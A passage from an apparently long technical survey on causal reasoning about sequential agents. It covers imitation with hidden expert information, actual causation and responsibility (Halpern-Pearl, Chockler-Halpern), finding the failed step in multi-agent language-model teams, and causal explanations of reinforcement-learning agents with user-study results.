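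In counterfactual teaching, the remedy Ortega and colleagues propose, the model acts during training and the expert says at each step what she would have done. The training penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the expert's action, and the episode continues from the model's own action. A log can't replace the expert. If the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the record no longer applies, and the prize may have been elsewhere in another episode that begins with the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues leave the case with only logs as an open problem, but note that the error is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

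*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that interaction with the environment is necessary and sufficient to prevent these errors from compounding. It treats the brake-light problem as a different kind of problem, because the imitator there has the information it needs but faces situations that differ from those in the expert's log.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests retraining on a game about opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of the first ten switches were the same in every game, but those of the last five varied, and only the expert knew them. A small network trained on expert games was too confident that its own guesses had opened the lock. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with failures marked, which reduced a measure of its overconfidence from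 1.39 to 0.18 but left its success rate at about 17 per cent.

Douglas and colleagues also found that a model can wrongly predict its own future actions. In a card game, players choose diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. Random players who start with diamonds win a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners in a log of random play started with hearts. A model that imitates the winners therefore usually starts with hearts, even though it would always win if it started with diamonds. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games would correct this, and they prove that such retraining leads to the best policy in the limit.

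### Errors in a language model's own history

A language model reads its earlier output as part of its input, so it may have the same problem. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its next predictions depend on text that now names Maxwell as the author, and it may then defend the guess. They did not test full-scale language models.

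Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to add the numbers for the words given at each turn to a running total. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. An update counted as correct if it added the right amount to the previous total, so the decline was not simply due to carrying a wrong total forward.

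Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also reduced it. Larger models were no less sensitive to their own errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to continue whatever text they are given, including text full of mistakes. This resembles the account of Ortega and colleagues, with the writer's carelessness as the hidden variable, but the experiment doesn't test whether models infer anything about a writer.

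*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used a similar task, in which a model kept a written count, adding 1 at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the count far more than the model's handling of each individual step. A mistake recorded in a language-model agent's log can therefore result from earlier text in the context even if nothing in the agent's files or tools has changed.

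## Identifying which step or which agent caused an outcome

In the last example, servicing the machine raises its chance of finishing the day's order by 12 percentage points. This is an average effect over many days. It doesn't show whether Tuesday's service caused the machine to finish Tuesday's order, because the machine might have stayed cool without it. The cause of a particular event is called an actual cause. People look for actual causes when they want to know which step made a run fail, or which agent in a team was responsible.

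### Where the "but for" test fails

Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. To apply it to an agent, an analyst changes one action, replays the episode with the same noise, and checks whether the outcome changes.

Suppose two reviewers check every command that an AI agent wants to run, and one objection is enough to block it. If both object to a command, neither objection alone is a but-for cause of the block, because if either reviewer had approved the command, the other would still have blocked it. Yet the objections are the only reason the command didn't run. It would have run if both reviewers had approved it, so the two objections together are a but-for cause, but this doesn't show how much each reviewer contributed.

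### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that also considers what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, use the version from 2005. Let X be one or more variables. Their values are an actual cause of an event if four conditions hold:

1. X really had those values, and the event really happened.
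2. There is a set W of other variables, called the witness, and a choice of values for them, such that the event would not have happened if W had taken those values and X had been different.
3. If X keeps its real values, the event still happens when all or part of W takes the chosen values.
4. No smaller part of X meets the first three conditions.

For the first reviewer's objection, the witness is the second reviewer's decision, changed to an approval. If both had approved, the command would have run, which satisfies condition 2. If only the second had approved, the first reviewer's objection would still have blocked the command, which satisfies condition 3. The first reviewer's objection is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second's.

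In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern defined a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (1 + |W|),

where |W| is the number of variables in the smallest witness that works. Each reviewer needs a witness of one variable, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. A reviewer who objected alone would have a responsibility of 1, because the witness would be empty.

These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total. If blocking a command required two objections, each objection would pass the but-for test and each reviewer would have a responsibility of 1. If five reviewers decide by majority and all object, two of them have to change their minds before any remaining objection passes the test, so each has a responsibility of 1/3.

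A later version of the definition requires every variable in the witness to keep its actual value. The cause is then the pair of objections, not the first objection by itself, because the command stays blocked as long as the second reviewer objects. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) calculates an agent's responsibility as m/k, where k is the number of actions in the cause and its witness, and m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. An agent that takes part in several causes gets the largest of these values. Each reviewer made one of the two objections, so each again gets 1/2.

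### Why an agent chose an action

Nashed and colleagues apply the 2005 definition to agents that plan using a Markov decision process. They explain why the agent chose a particular action in a particular state, but not why an action with a random result turned out well or badly.

The possible causes are the variables in the calculation that led to the choice:

| Type of variable | Question about the choice |
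|---|---|
| State factors, the features of the current state | Would the agent have acted differently in another situation? |
| Rewards | Would it have acted differently if a goal had been worth more or less? |
| Transitions | Would it have acted differently if an action had been more or less reliable? |
| Values of future states | Which future situations made this action attractive? |

For state factors, the policy stays fixed and the analyst changes the state. For rewards and transitions, the state stays fixed and the analyst recalculates the policy from

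V(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of state s, T is the probability of each next state s′, R is the reward, and γ sets how much less later rewards count. If the policy is a neural network, usually only the state factors are available, because the network doesn't contain rewards and transitions in a form people can interpret.

The analyst also decides which variables to treat as background. Nashed and colleagues compare this to explaining a house fire, where oxygen was necessary but few people would want an explanation that names it as the cause.

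In a simplified case study, a robot crosses a grid towards one of several goals and can stop for repairs. In one state it moves left, and the method finds three causes, each scored by how strongly it affects the choice: the short time left before a breakdown (0.85), the robot's position (0.68) and the lack of a repair station there (0.60). If the robot had gone straight to goal 2, it would have broken down on the way.

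In another state, the rewards of goals 1 and 3 are both causes of moving left when each repair costs 1 point. When a repair earns 2 points instead, only goal 3's reward remains a cause. The robot plans to keep returning for repairs, so it would never reach goal 1. Nashed and colleagues point out that such an explanation can reveal a badly specified objective.

### Exact and approximate searches

The method arranges the variables in layers and works backwards from the action, testing every candidate cause with every possible witness. It finds all the causes exactly if the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead and every variable has a limited number of values. Each variable can be in the cause, in the witness or in neither, so n variables give 3^n combinations before the search tries different values. Ten variables give 59,049 combinations and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

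To handle larger problems, Nashed and colleagues cut off the graph after a fixed number of steps, limit the size of the witness, or keep only the most influential future states at each step. Their main algorithm, Mean RESP, scores a candidate cause by how often it meets the definition across many witnesses and alternative values, giving larger witnesses less weight. Its scores therefore generally differ from Chockler and Halpern's, which depend only on the smallest witness.

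Mean RESP can also test a random sample of combinations. The sampled version never reports a false cause, because a positive score requires a combination that meets the definition, but it can miss real causes. The chance of missing a cause with a score of ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)^n, which is about 8 per cent when ρ = 0.05 and n = 50.

In tests on the Lunar Lander simulator, the exact algorithm's running time grew exponentially with the number of features, while the sampled version stayed fast. Nashed and colleagues compared Mean RESP with a Shapley-value method in four environments. On average, the two methods' lists of the most important features differed by about 10 to 20 per cent. There was no correct list to compare them with, so the difference doesn't show which method is better. In a user study, people preferred the causal explanations to those from older methods that don't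 use a formal definition of cause.

### When agents react to one another

Changing one action can change the conditions in which agents act later. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic use stories about poison to illustrate the problems this causes.

An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and uses the second only if the water is not already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. If he hadn't, he would have done so at the second chance, so the first poisoning fails the but-for test. Saving the victim would require preventing the first poisoning and also keeping him from using the second chance. The but-for cause is therefore that he poisoned the water the first time and didn't poison it the second time, which is odd because not poisoning someone shouldn't help to cause their death. The later Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this by putting the second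 action in the witness, the set of variables held at their actual values. With the second action held at not poisoning, the victim would have survived without the first poisoning, so the definition identifies the first poisoning as the cause.

But that definition gives a strange answer in another story. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison stays in the wine, putting the antidote there instead would save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause. But the assassin would have responded to that choice by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard couldn't have prevented the death.

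Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose another definition. It starts with a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome, and divides that set into a cause and a witness. An action belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the changed episode, and to the witness otherwise. Under this definition, the cause is the first poisoning in one story and the poisoning of the wine in the other.

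The m/k formula also means an agent could halve its responsibility by being ready to repeat its mistake. An assassin who would have given up after a failed attempt has a responsibility of 1, while one who would have tried again has a responsibility of 1/2, because the set then contains two actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by not counting an agent's own actions in the witness, which gives both assassins a responsibility of 1.

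These problems also arose when the researchers simulated Goofspiel, a card game, with 12 actions per game. Under the later Halpern-Pearl definition, most games had at least 13 actual causes. In most games, at least two actions counted as part of a cause even though the player would have had different information in the counterfactual version of the game. Correcting the causes changed the players' responsibilities by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the responsibility formula.

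Finding all the causes in a long episode takes a large search. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find causes, then calculates responsibility from them. The search spends most of its time on promising combinations of actions.

### Effects that pass through another agent

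Responsibility depends on how many actions would have to change, but it doesn't measure how much difference an action made. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies that difference in a version of the sepsis simulator where an AI suggests treatments and a clinician can override them. If a different suggestion would have saved a patient who died, that may be because the alternative treatment was better, or only because suggesting it would have prompted the clinician to step in.

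To measure the part of the effect that passes through the clinician, the researchers compare three versions of the episode:

1. The AI makes the alternative suggestion, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI makes its original suggestion, and everything happens as recorded.
3. The AI makes its original suggestion and repeats its recorded later actions, but the clinician takes the later actions from version 1.

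The difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2 is the clinician-specific effect. An older method lets the clinician respond to the changed suggestion but holds the AI's later actions fixed while the clinician decides. If the clinician ignores the suggestions and responds only to the patient's condition, the older method always gives zero. The new method can still detect an effect, because the alternative treatment changes the patient's condition in version 1.

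### Dividing an effect between agents and environment

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an action into the part that passes through all the agents' later actions and the part that passes through the environment. In the paper's example, treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82.

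| Treatment at step 10 | Everyone's later actions | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after the drugs | 0.374 |
| Drugs | As they would have been after the drugs | 0.82 |

Changing only the later actions raises the probability by 0.374, which is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician and the AI. Changing the treatment as well adds the remaining 0.82 − 0.374 = 0.446, which passes through the patient's condition. The agents' later actions therefore account for 45.6 per cent of the effect, and the patient's condition for 54.4 per cent.

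The division depends on which part changes first. Suppose giving the drugs but keeping the recorded later actions would have succeeded with probability 0.7. If we changed the treatment first, we would then attribute 0.7 to the patient's condition and only 0.12 to the agents. Both divisions add up to 0.82. Direct and indirect effects had the same problem in the network with two redundant components.

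The method then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' 0.374 between the clinician and the AI, based on the effect that passes through each possible group of agents. It divides the 0.446 among the patient's states according to how much knowing the noise at each step would reduce the variance of the effect. If knowing the noise at step 11 removed half of the variance, that state would receive 0.223. A fully predictable environment has no variance to divide, so the method leaves the states' part whole.

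All these figures are counterfactual probabilities, so data alone can't determine them. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes are put in order and a higher noise value never leads to an outcome earlier in that order. Any set of transition probabilities is compatible with this assumption. But a different order can give a different counterfactual, as the example with four next states showed.

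### Finding the failed step in a team of language models

Developers often combine several language-model agents, with one planning, another browsing the web and another reading files. When such a team fails, somebody has to read a long log to find out why. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do this instead.

A mistake is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusting to the correction. If a run has several decisive errors, the failure is attributed to the earliest one, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

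The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that required tools such as a web browser. One system, Magentic-One, was built by hand and has five agents. An algorithm assembled the others. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion. They worked from the logs without rerunning the systems, so the labels are judgements about what a corrected run would have done.

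Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly judged which half of the log contained the error. They tested each method on both types of team, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the team's question. The table shows each method's average over these four settings.

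| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log at once was the best way to find the agent responsible, but it was worse than guessing for finding the step. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the step, but only slightly better than guessing. This may be partly because that method stops at the first mistake, even if correcting that mistake would not have made the run succeed.

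Accuracy also depended on the length of the log, which the averages don't show. The automatically assembled teams took at most ten steps, so guessing the step was fairly easy. Magentic-One's logs had up to 130 steps, and in the longest ones all three methods found almost none of the decisive errors. Combining two methods, by first choosing the agent from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on Magentic-One to 12.3 per cent. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so these scores don't show how well current models would do.

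Rough answers can still be useful. Reading the whole log placed the error within five steps of the experts' label in 43 per cent of Magentic-One's failures. Over all of Magentic-One's failures combined, each method also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error.

### Whether there is one decisive step

An engineer who has saved a team's state before every step can carry out the replay in the definition by restoring the state, replacing one action and letting the agents continue. But the result depends on several choices that the definition does not specify.

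Whether a step was decisive depends on what counts as a correct action in its place. A language model can write almost anything, so the first agent could have written the right answer to the whole task by luck. If such a replacement were allowed, nearly every step would be decisive. A sensible replacement uses only what the agent knew at the time, but there may be several, such as searching again or asking the user, and they may not work equally well.

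The result also depends on what happens after the repair. Suppose one agent misreads a date at step 3, and another uses a wrong formula at step 8 regardless of the date. Either mistake alone makes the answer wrong. If the agents continue as usual after the repair, correcting only one of the mistakes doesn't fix the answer, so neither step is decisive, although each mistake has a responsibility of 1/2, like the reviewers' objections. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Correcting step 3 then also corrects step 8, which makes step 3 decisive.

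In other runs, any of several corrections would work. If an agent copies a number wrongly at step 3 and a checker misses it at step 8, correcting either step would make the run succeed. Both steps have a responsibility of 1, and the rule of choosing the earliest error selects step 3. An engineer might prefer to improve the checker, because a better checker could catch other mistakes too.

Most language-model agents also behave randomly, so a repair changes the probability of success instead of guaranteeing it. A successful replay proves little by itself, because the team might have succeeded on a second attempt without the repair. The engineer therefore needs to compare replays with the repair to replays that keep the original step. Suppose she gets these results:

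| Step | Success with the original step | Success with the repair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| 8 | 10% | 70% | 60 points |

Step 3 is the earliest step whose repair usually works, but repairing step 8 raises the success rate more. If a repair had to work at least 60 per cent of the time for a step to count as decisive, only step 8 would qualify. The replays provide the success rates, but someone still has to choose the rule for picking a single step based on them.

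Testing every step can require many replays. Detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent takes about 40 replays with the repair and 40 without it, using the same formula as for simulator experiments. A run of 50 steps would therefore need 4,000 replays, and at the usual 5 per cent error rate, two or three steps could appear to matter by chance. A language model can reduce the number of replays by suggesting a few likely steps from the log, so that only those need testing.

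## Explaining an agent's choices to the people who rely on it

Most people who work with an agent can't replay its episodes. When it does something unexpected, they ask why it did that, or why it didn't do what they would have done. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which people most wanted answers to "why" and "why not" questions, and proposes a way to answer both from a causal model.

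### From a causal chain to an answer

The action influence model is a structural causal model in which every arrow belongs to one of the agent's actions, so a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train an army and attack an opponent. The agent has four actions, and its model has nine variables.

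The researchers draw the graph by hand and fit the equations while the agent trains. Each recorded step contains a state, an action and the next state, and they use it to update only the equations for that action. For example, when the agent builds a supply depot, they update the equation for how the number of depots depends on the number of workers. Linear regression was usually good enough for fitting the equations.

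To answer a "why" question, the method starts from the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. A long chain would overwhelm most people, so the answer includes only the first and last links.

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, which it needs to support a larger army, and a player asks why it didn't build barracks, where soldiers train. The method then compares the causal chains for the two choices.

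1. The chain for the actual action runs from supply depots to army size to destroyed enemy units and buildings. At this moment the agent has 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units.
2. The chain for the alternative runs from barracks to army size to the same rewards. The method works out the conditions under which the model would favour building barracks, which are 3 depots and the same values for everything else.
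3. The two sets of values differ only in the number of depots, so the answer is about depots.

The player is told, roughly, that building a depot was more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The explanation leaves out the numbers 1 and 3, so the player doesn't learn how many depots would have changed the answer.

### What people learnt from the explanations

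Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. One group received no explanations. Another received explanations from an older method, which lists the variables that an action is likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one from the graph described above and the other from a more detailed graph with finer actions.

All participants watched five short clips of the agent playing, and those given explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions about the clips. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0.

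| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

People without explanations scored barely higher than the 8 points they would have got by always answering "I don't know". If no points came from "I don't know" answers, the averages correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with causal explanations and 4.2 without explanations.

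The causal explanations were significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). No other two groups differed significantly, including comparisons with the detailed graph. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the gain over no explanation runs from 0.5 to 4.3 points, or from about a quarter of a correct prediction to about two.

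Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Causal explanations scored significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations for completeness (by about 0.9), sufficient detail (1.0) and satisfaction (0.7). They scored only 0.4 higher for how well people felt they understood the agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of the four trust ratings differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction to develop, or that their agent isn't a trustworthy player. If the agent does play badly, the result is a good one, because explanations shouldn't make people trust it more.

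### Adding the action that comes next

The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began with a study in which thirty participants watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of what they saw. Actions and features of the game came up most often, followed by references to the future. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers for an attack.

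Psychologists call this structure an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, which enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident. The new method looks for what the paper calls the distal action, the later action that depends most on the current one. It trains a small neural network on past sequences of states and actions to predict the distal action, and includes the prediction in the explanation only if that action also appears in the causal chain.

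Suppose the agent trains a soldier and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. With the older method, the explanation is that a soldier increases the size of the army, and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. With the newer one, the explanation is that the army has fewer than the ideal 18 units, and that training a soldier enables an attack, which serves the same goal.

Ninety people tried three tasks based on the game. Each person did one task without explanations, one with the older causal explanations and one with the new ones. In tasks one and two, they predicted the agent's next action. In task three, they worked alongside the agent and chose their own next action.

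| Correct answers | No explanation | Causal | With the enabled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an opponent | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations were significantly better than none in all three tasks, but significantly better than the older causal ones only in the joint task, where people worked with the agent. The ratings showed a similar pattern. In the joint task, people gave the new explanations full marks in about 40 per cent of ratings on each measure, compared with about 20 per cent for the older ones. In the rescue task, the ratings did not clearly differ.

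The older explanations did worse than one would expect from the first study. They were significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting task, and only in a test that treats every answer as independent (p = 0.019), even though each participant gave four answers per task. A test on participants' scores gave p = 0.056.

The paper doesn't establish why the new explanations helped so much in the joint task. They may have helped because they mentioned the next useful action, which was close to what the participants had to work out. The new method also added the enabled action and replaced the fitted equations with a decision tree, and the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

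### Consequences of an action and reasons for choosing it

The decision tree is meant to address an objection that the follow-up paper raises to action influence models. The models' equations describe the environment, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, but that may not be why the agent chose it.

A second StarCraft agent might build a supply depot whenever the game clock shows an even minute. Depots would have the same consequences as before, so with the same graph and equations the method would give the same explanation, which would be false. The maze agent shows that this problem is realistic. It turned left on sand and right on grass, but a causal chain from turning left to the reward would suggest that it was heading for the pill.

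The decision tree is a surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the agent. It learns from recorded states to predict the agent's actions. The method takes the thresholds on the path to an action as the reasons for it, then removes any that don't appear in the causal chain. To explain why the agent didn't take another action, the method moves a value just across a threshold and checks whether the tree then predicts that action.

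The researchers measured how often each model predicted the agent's next action correctly.

| Environment | Best fitted equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree was better in every environment, but in Lunar Lander it disagreed with the agent more than a quarter of the time. In those cases, the explanation is for an action the tree wouldn't have chosen. To keep explanations short, the researchers allowed the tree only as many end points as the agent has actions, so each action has a single rule even if the agent takes it for different reasons in different situations.

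Even a tree that imitates the agent accurately can be right for the wrong reason, like the network that learnt to brake when the dashboard light was on. A better check than accuracy is to run the agent itself in the changed state. In the barracks example, an engineer could set up the same position with three supply depots and see whether the agent builds barracks. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, however well the model predicts ordinary play.

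Researchers can avoid the surrogate by training an agent whose policy is already readable, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 54 that take this approach and 34 that fit a surrogate. A readable policy doesn't describe the consequences of the agent's actions, so a causal model of the environment is still useful.

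### Training and explaining with the same model

Both of these methods need a hand-drawn causal graph, which may be impractical in large environments. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead learn the graph from recorded steps. They draw an arrow from a present variable to a future one if the two remain dependent when all other present variables and actions are held constant. They still have to supply the list of variables and the reward function, and they assume that variables at the next step don't affect one another.

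Neural networks then learn how each future variable depends on its causes. They give every cause a weight that changes with the action, and the explanation omits causes with small weights. To explain an action, the method simulates the next few steps with the agent's policy and traces the paths from the present state to the rewards. In Lunar Lander, for instance, firing the engines changes the craft's speed and rotation, which change its angle and its distance from the landing site.

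In a small test environment with misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3 per cent of the true dependencies. Learning a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0 per cent, and using the weights without first learning a graph recovered 90.0 per cent. Yu and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

Their answer to the objection is to train the agent on steps simulated by the same causal model that later explains it. The agent then learns only about consequences in the model, which makes the explanation more likely to match what it learnt. In four control and strategy tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained with ordinary, unreadable models. But the policy is a separate network, and it could still respond to something that merely correlates with the right action. The Lunar Lander explanation also came from a model fitted after training,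 so this answer doesn't apply to it.

Errors in the learned graph can reveal gaps in the agent's experience. In a StarCraft task, the model had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely trying to build more workers. In Lunar Lander, no variable appeared to cause the craft to come to rest, again because the data contained too few examples. Yu and colleagues infer that coming to rest was unimportant to the policy, but a lack of data about what causes an event doesn't show what the policy responds to.

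### Simulating other ways the scene could have gone

Other drivers react to a self-driving car, which makes a fixed causal graph hard to draw. The method in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires only a simulator that can continue a traffic scene in different plausible ways. It rewinds to a moment before the action being explained, simulates many continuations, and records whether the car takes the same action in each.

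The method uses the simulations to explain both the purpose of the car's action and its outside causes. It identifies the purpose by comparing average rewards, such as travel time, between the runs with and without the action. It identifies the outside causes by fitting a simple model that predicts the action from what the other vehicles do, then ranking their behaviours by their weight in that prediction. In one example, the car changed lanes to reach its destination sooner, and staying would have been slower because the vehicle in front was slow and braking.

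This is a stronger reply to the objection, provided the simulator uses the car's real decision procedure. The explanation then depends on what the car chooses when the traffic changes, so a different policy could lead to a different explanation.

Comparing rewards this way can still mislead. Suppose the vehicle in front brakes in half the simulations. The car then always changes lanes and takes 25 seconds, when staying would have taken 35. In the other half, the car stays in its lane and takes 20 seconds. Runs with a lane change are 5 seconds slower on average, although changing lanes saves 10 seconds whenever the car does it. The braking is a confounder because it affects both whether the car changes lanes and how long the trip takes. Running each simulated scene twice, once with the lane change and once without, would give the correct figure.

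Gyevnar and colleagues report that their method found the same causes as expert explanations of the driving scenarios, even with many vehicles present. In a user study, people rated its explanations at least as highly as good ones written by other participants, and its explanations increased their trust in self-driving cars.

A related approach shows people what an alternative action would have led to. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Amitai and colleagues that compares the future rewards of the chosen action and an alternative, but changes the action at only one step. This comparison can show that the alternative was worse, but, as with the action influence model, the agent may have chosen the better action for another reason.

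### Questions in ordinary language

All these methods require someone to turn a question into a precise change. Language models can do some of this work, and *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) combines them with simulations of several agents. Kim and colleagues' system, TalkToAgent, answers questions about an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in connected tanks at the right level. One language model chooses a tool for each question and another describes the result. Three more write, check and correct any code the system needs.

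A user can ask what would happen if a pump ran at 2.5 volts for a while, or if a simple on-off controller replaced the agent. The system can also turn a vague request for more cautious behaviour into a number α, using

new action = previous new action + α·(agent's action − previous new action).

With α = 0.3, if the pump was at 2 volts and the agent chose 4, the new voltage would be 2 + 0.3·2 = 2.6. The system then runs the simulator with the altered actions and compares the water levels and rewards with those of the original run.

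On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool 97.5 per cent of the time when its instructions included examples, compared with 88.7 per cent for the smallest model tested. Kim and colleagues also found that the model that corrected code greatly reduced failed attempts to write a new controller. They judged the written explanations themselves, without outside participants.

The simulated outcome is reliable if the simulator is, but a language model writes the text around it. The model also receives a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate the results to that description. Even when the right tool has been chosen, the model could therefore base a fluent explanation on the description instead of the simulation results. One could test this by giving the model results from a different run and checking whether its explanation changes.

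| Method | What it needs | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | Hand-drawn graph, training records | Predictions, satisfaction and trust of 120 people |
| Enabling chains | The same, plus a decision tree and a predictor of later actions | Predictions and satisfaction of 90 people |
| Causal world model | List of variables, reward function, recorded steps | Recovered dependencies, the agent's performance |
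| Simulated traffic | Simulator that includes the other drivers | Agreement with experts, people's ratings and trust |
| TalkToAgent | Simulator, the agent's policy, language models | Choice of tool, failures in writing code |

### Checking that an explanation is about this agent

Some evaluations would give a good result to almost any explanation. In their 2025 survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues introduce a method that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. A feature's importance is the average size of

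∂(next state) / ∂(feature),

which measures how strongly the feature affects what happens next. They report that these explanations varied 82 per cent less between similar states than random ones did, with a reduction of 96 per cent for CartPole and 68 per cent for Lunar Lander.

Random explanations are a very weak comparison because they vary by design. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083, and the random explanations had variances of 0.076 and 0.074. A method that gave the same answer in every state would explain nothing, but it would have zero variance and score a 100 per cent reduction. The survey concludes that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones, but this experiment didn't include a correlational method such as a saliency map.

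The formula also doesn't include the policy, so an agent that ignored the pole's angle and pushed the cart at random would receive the same importance scores for the same states and actions. The method correctly found that the angle matters most in CartPole, and it predicted the next state almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9997, but both results are about the physics of the pole.

This suggests testing any method by applying it to two agents that act alike in ordinary situations but for different reasons, and checking whether the explanations differ. The two maze agents would suit this test because randomised tests in the simulator have already shown what each one follows. If a method gives the same explanation for both, it is describing the maze rather than the agents' reasons.

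The same idea would improve user studies. When an agent plays well, people can often predict its actions by working out what a good player would do, so an explanation of the game may raise their scores without telling them anything about the agent. Their predictions are more informative when the agent's reason and the good reason lead to different actions, as in a maze with the pill on the left and grass on the floor. Someone who understands the floor-following agent will predict that it turns right and misses the pill.
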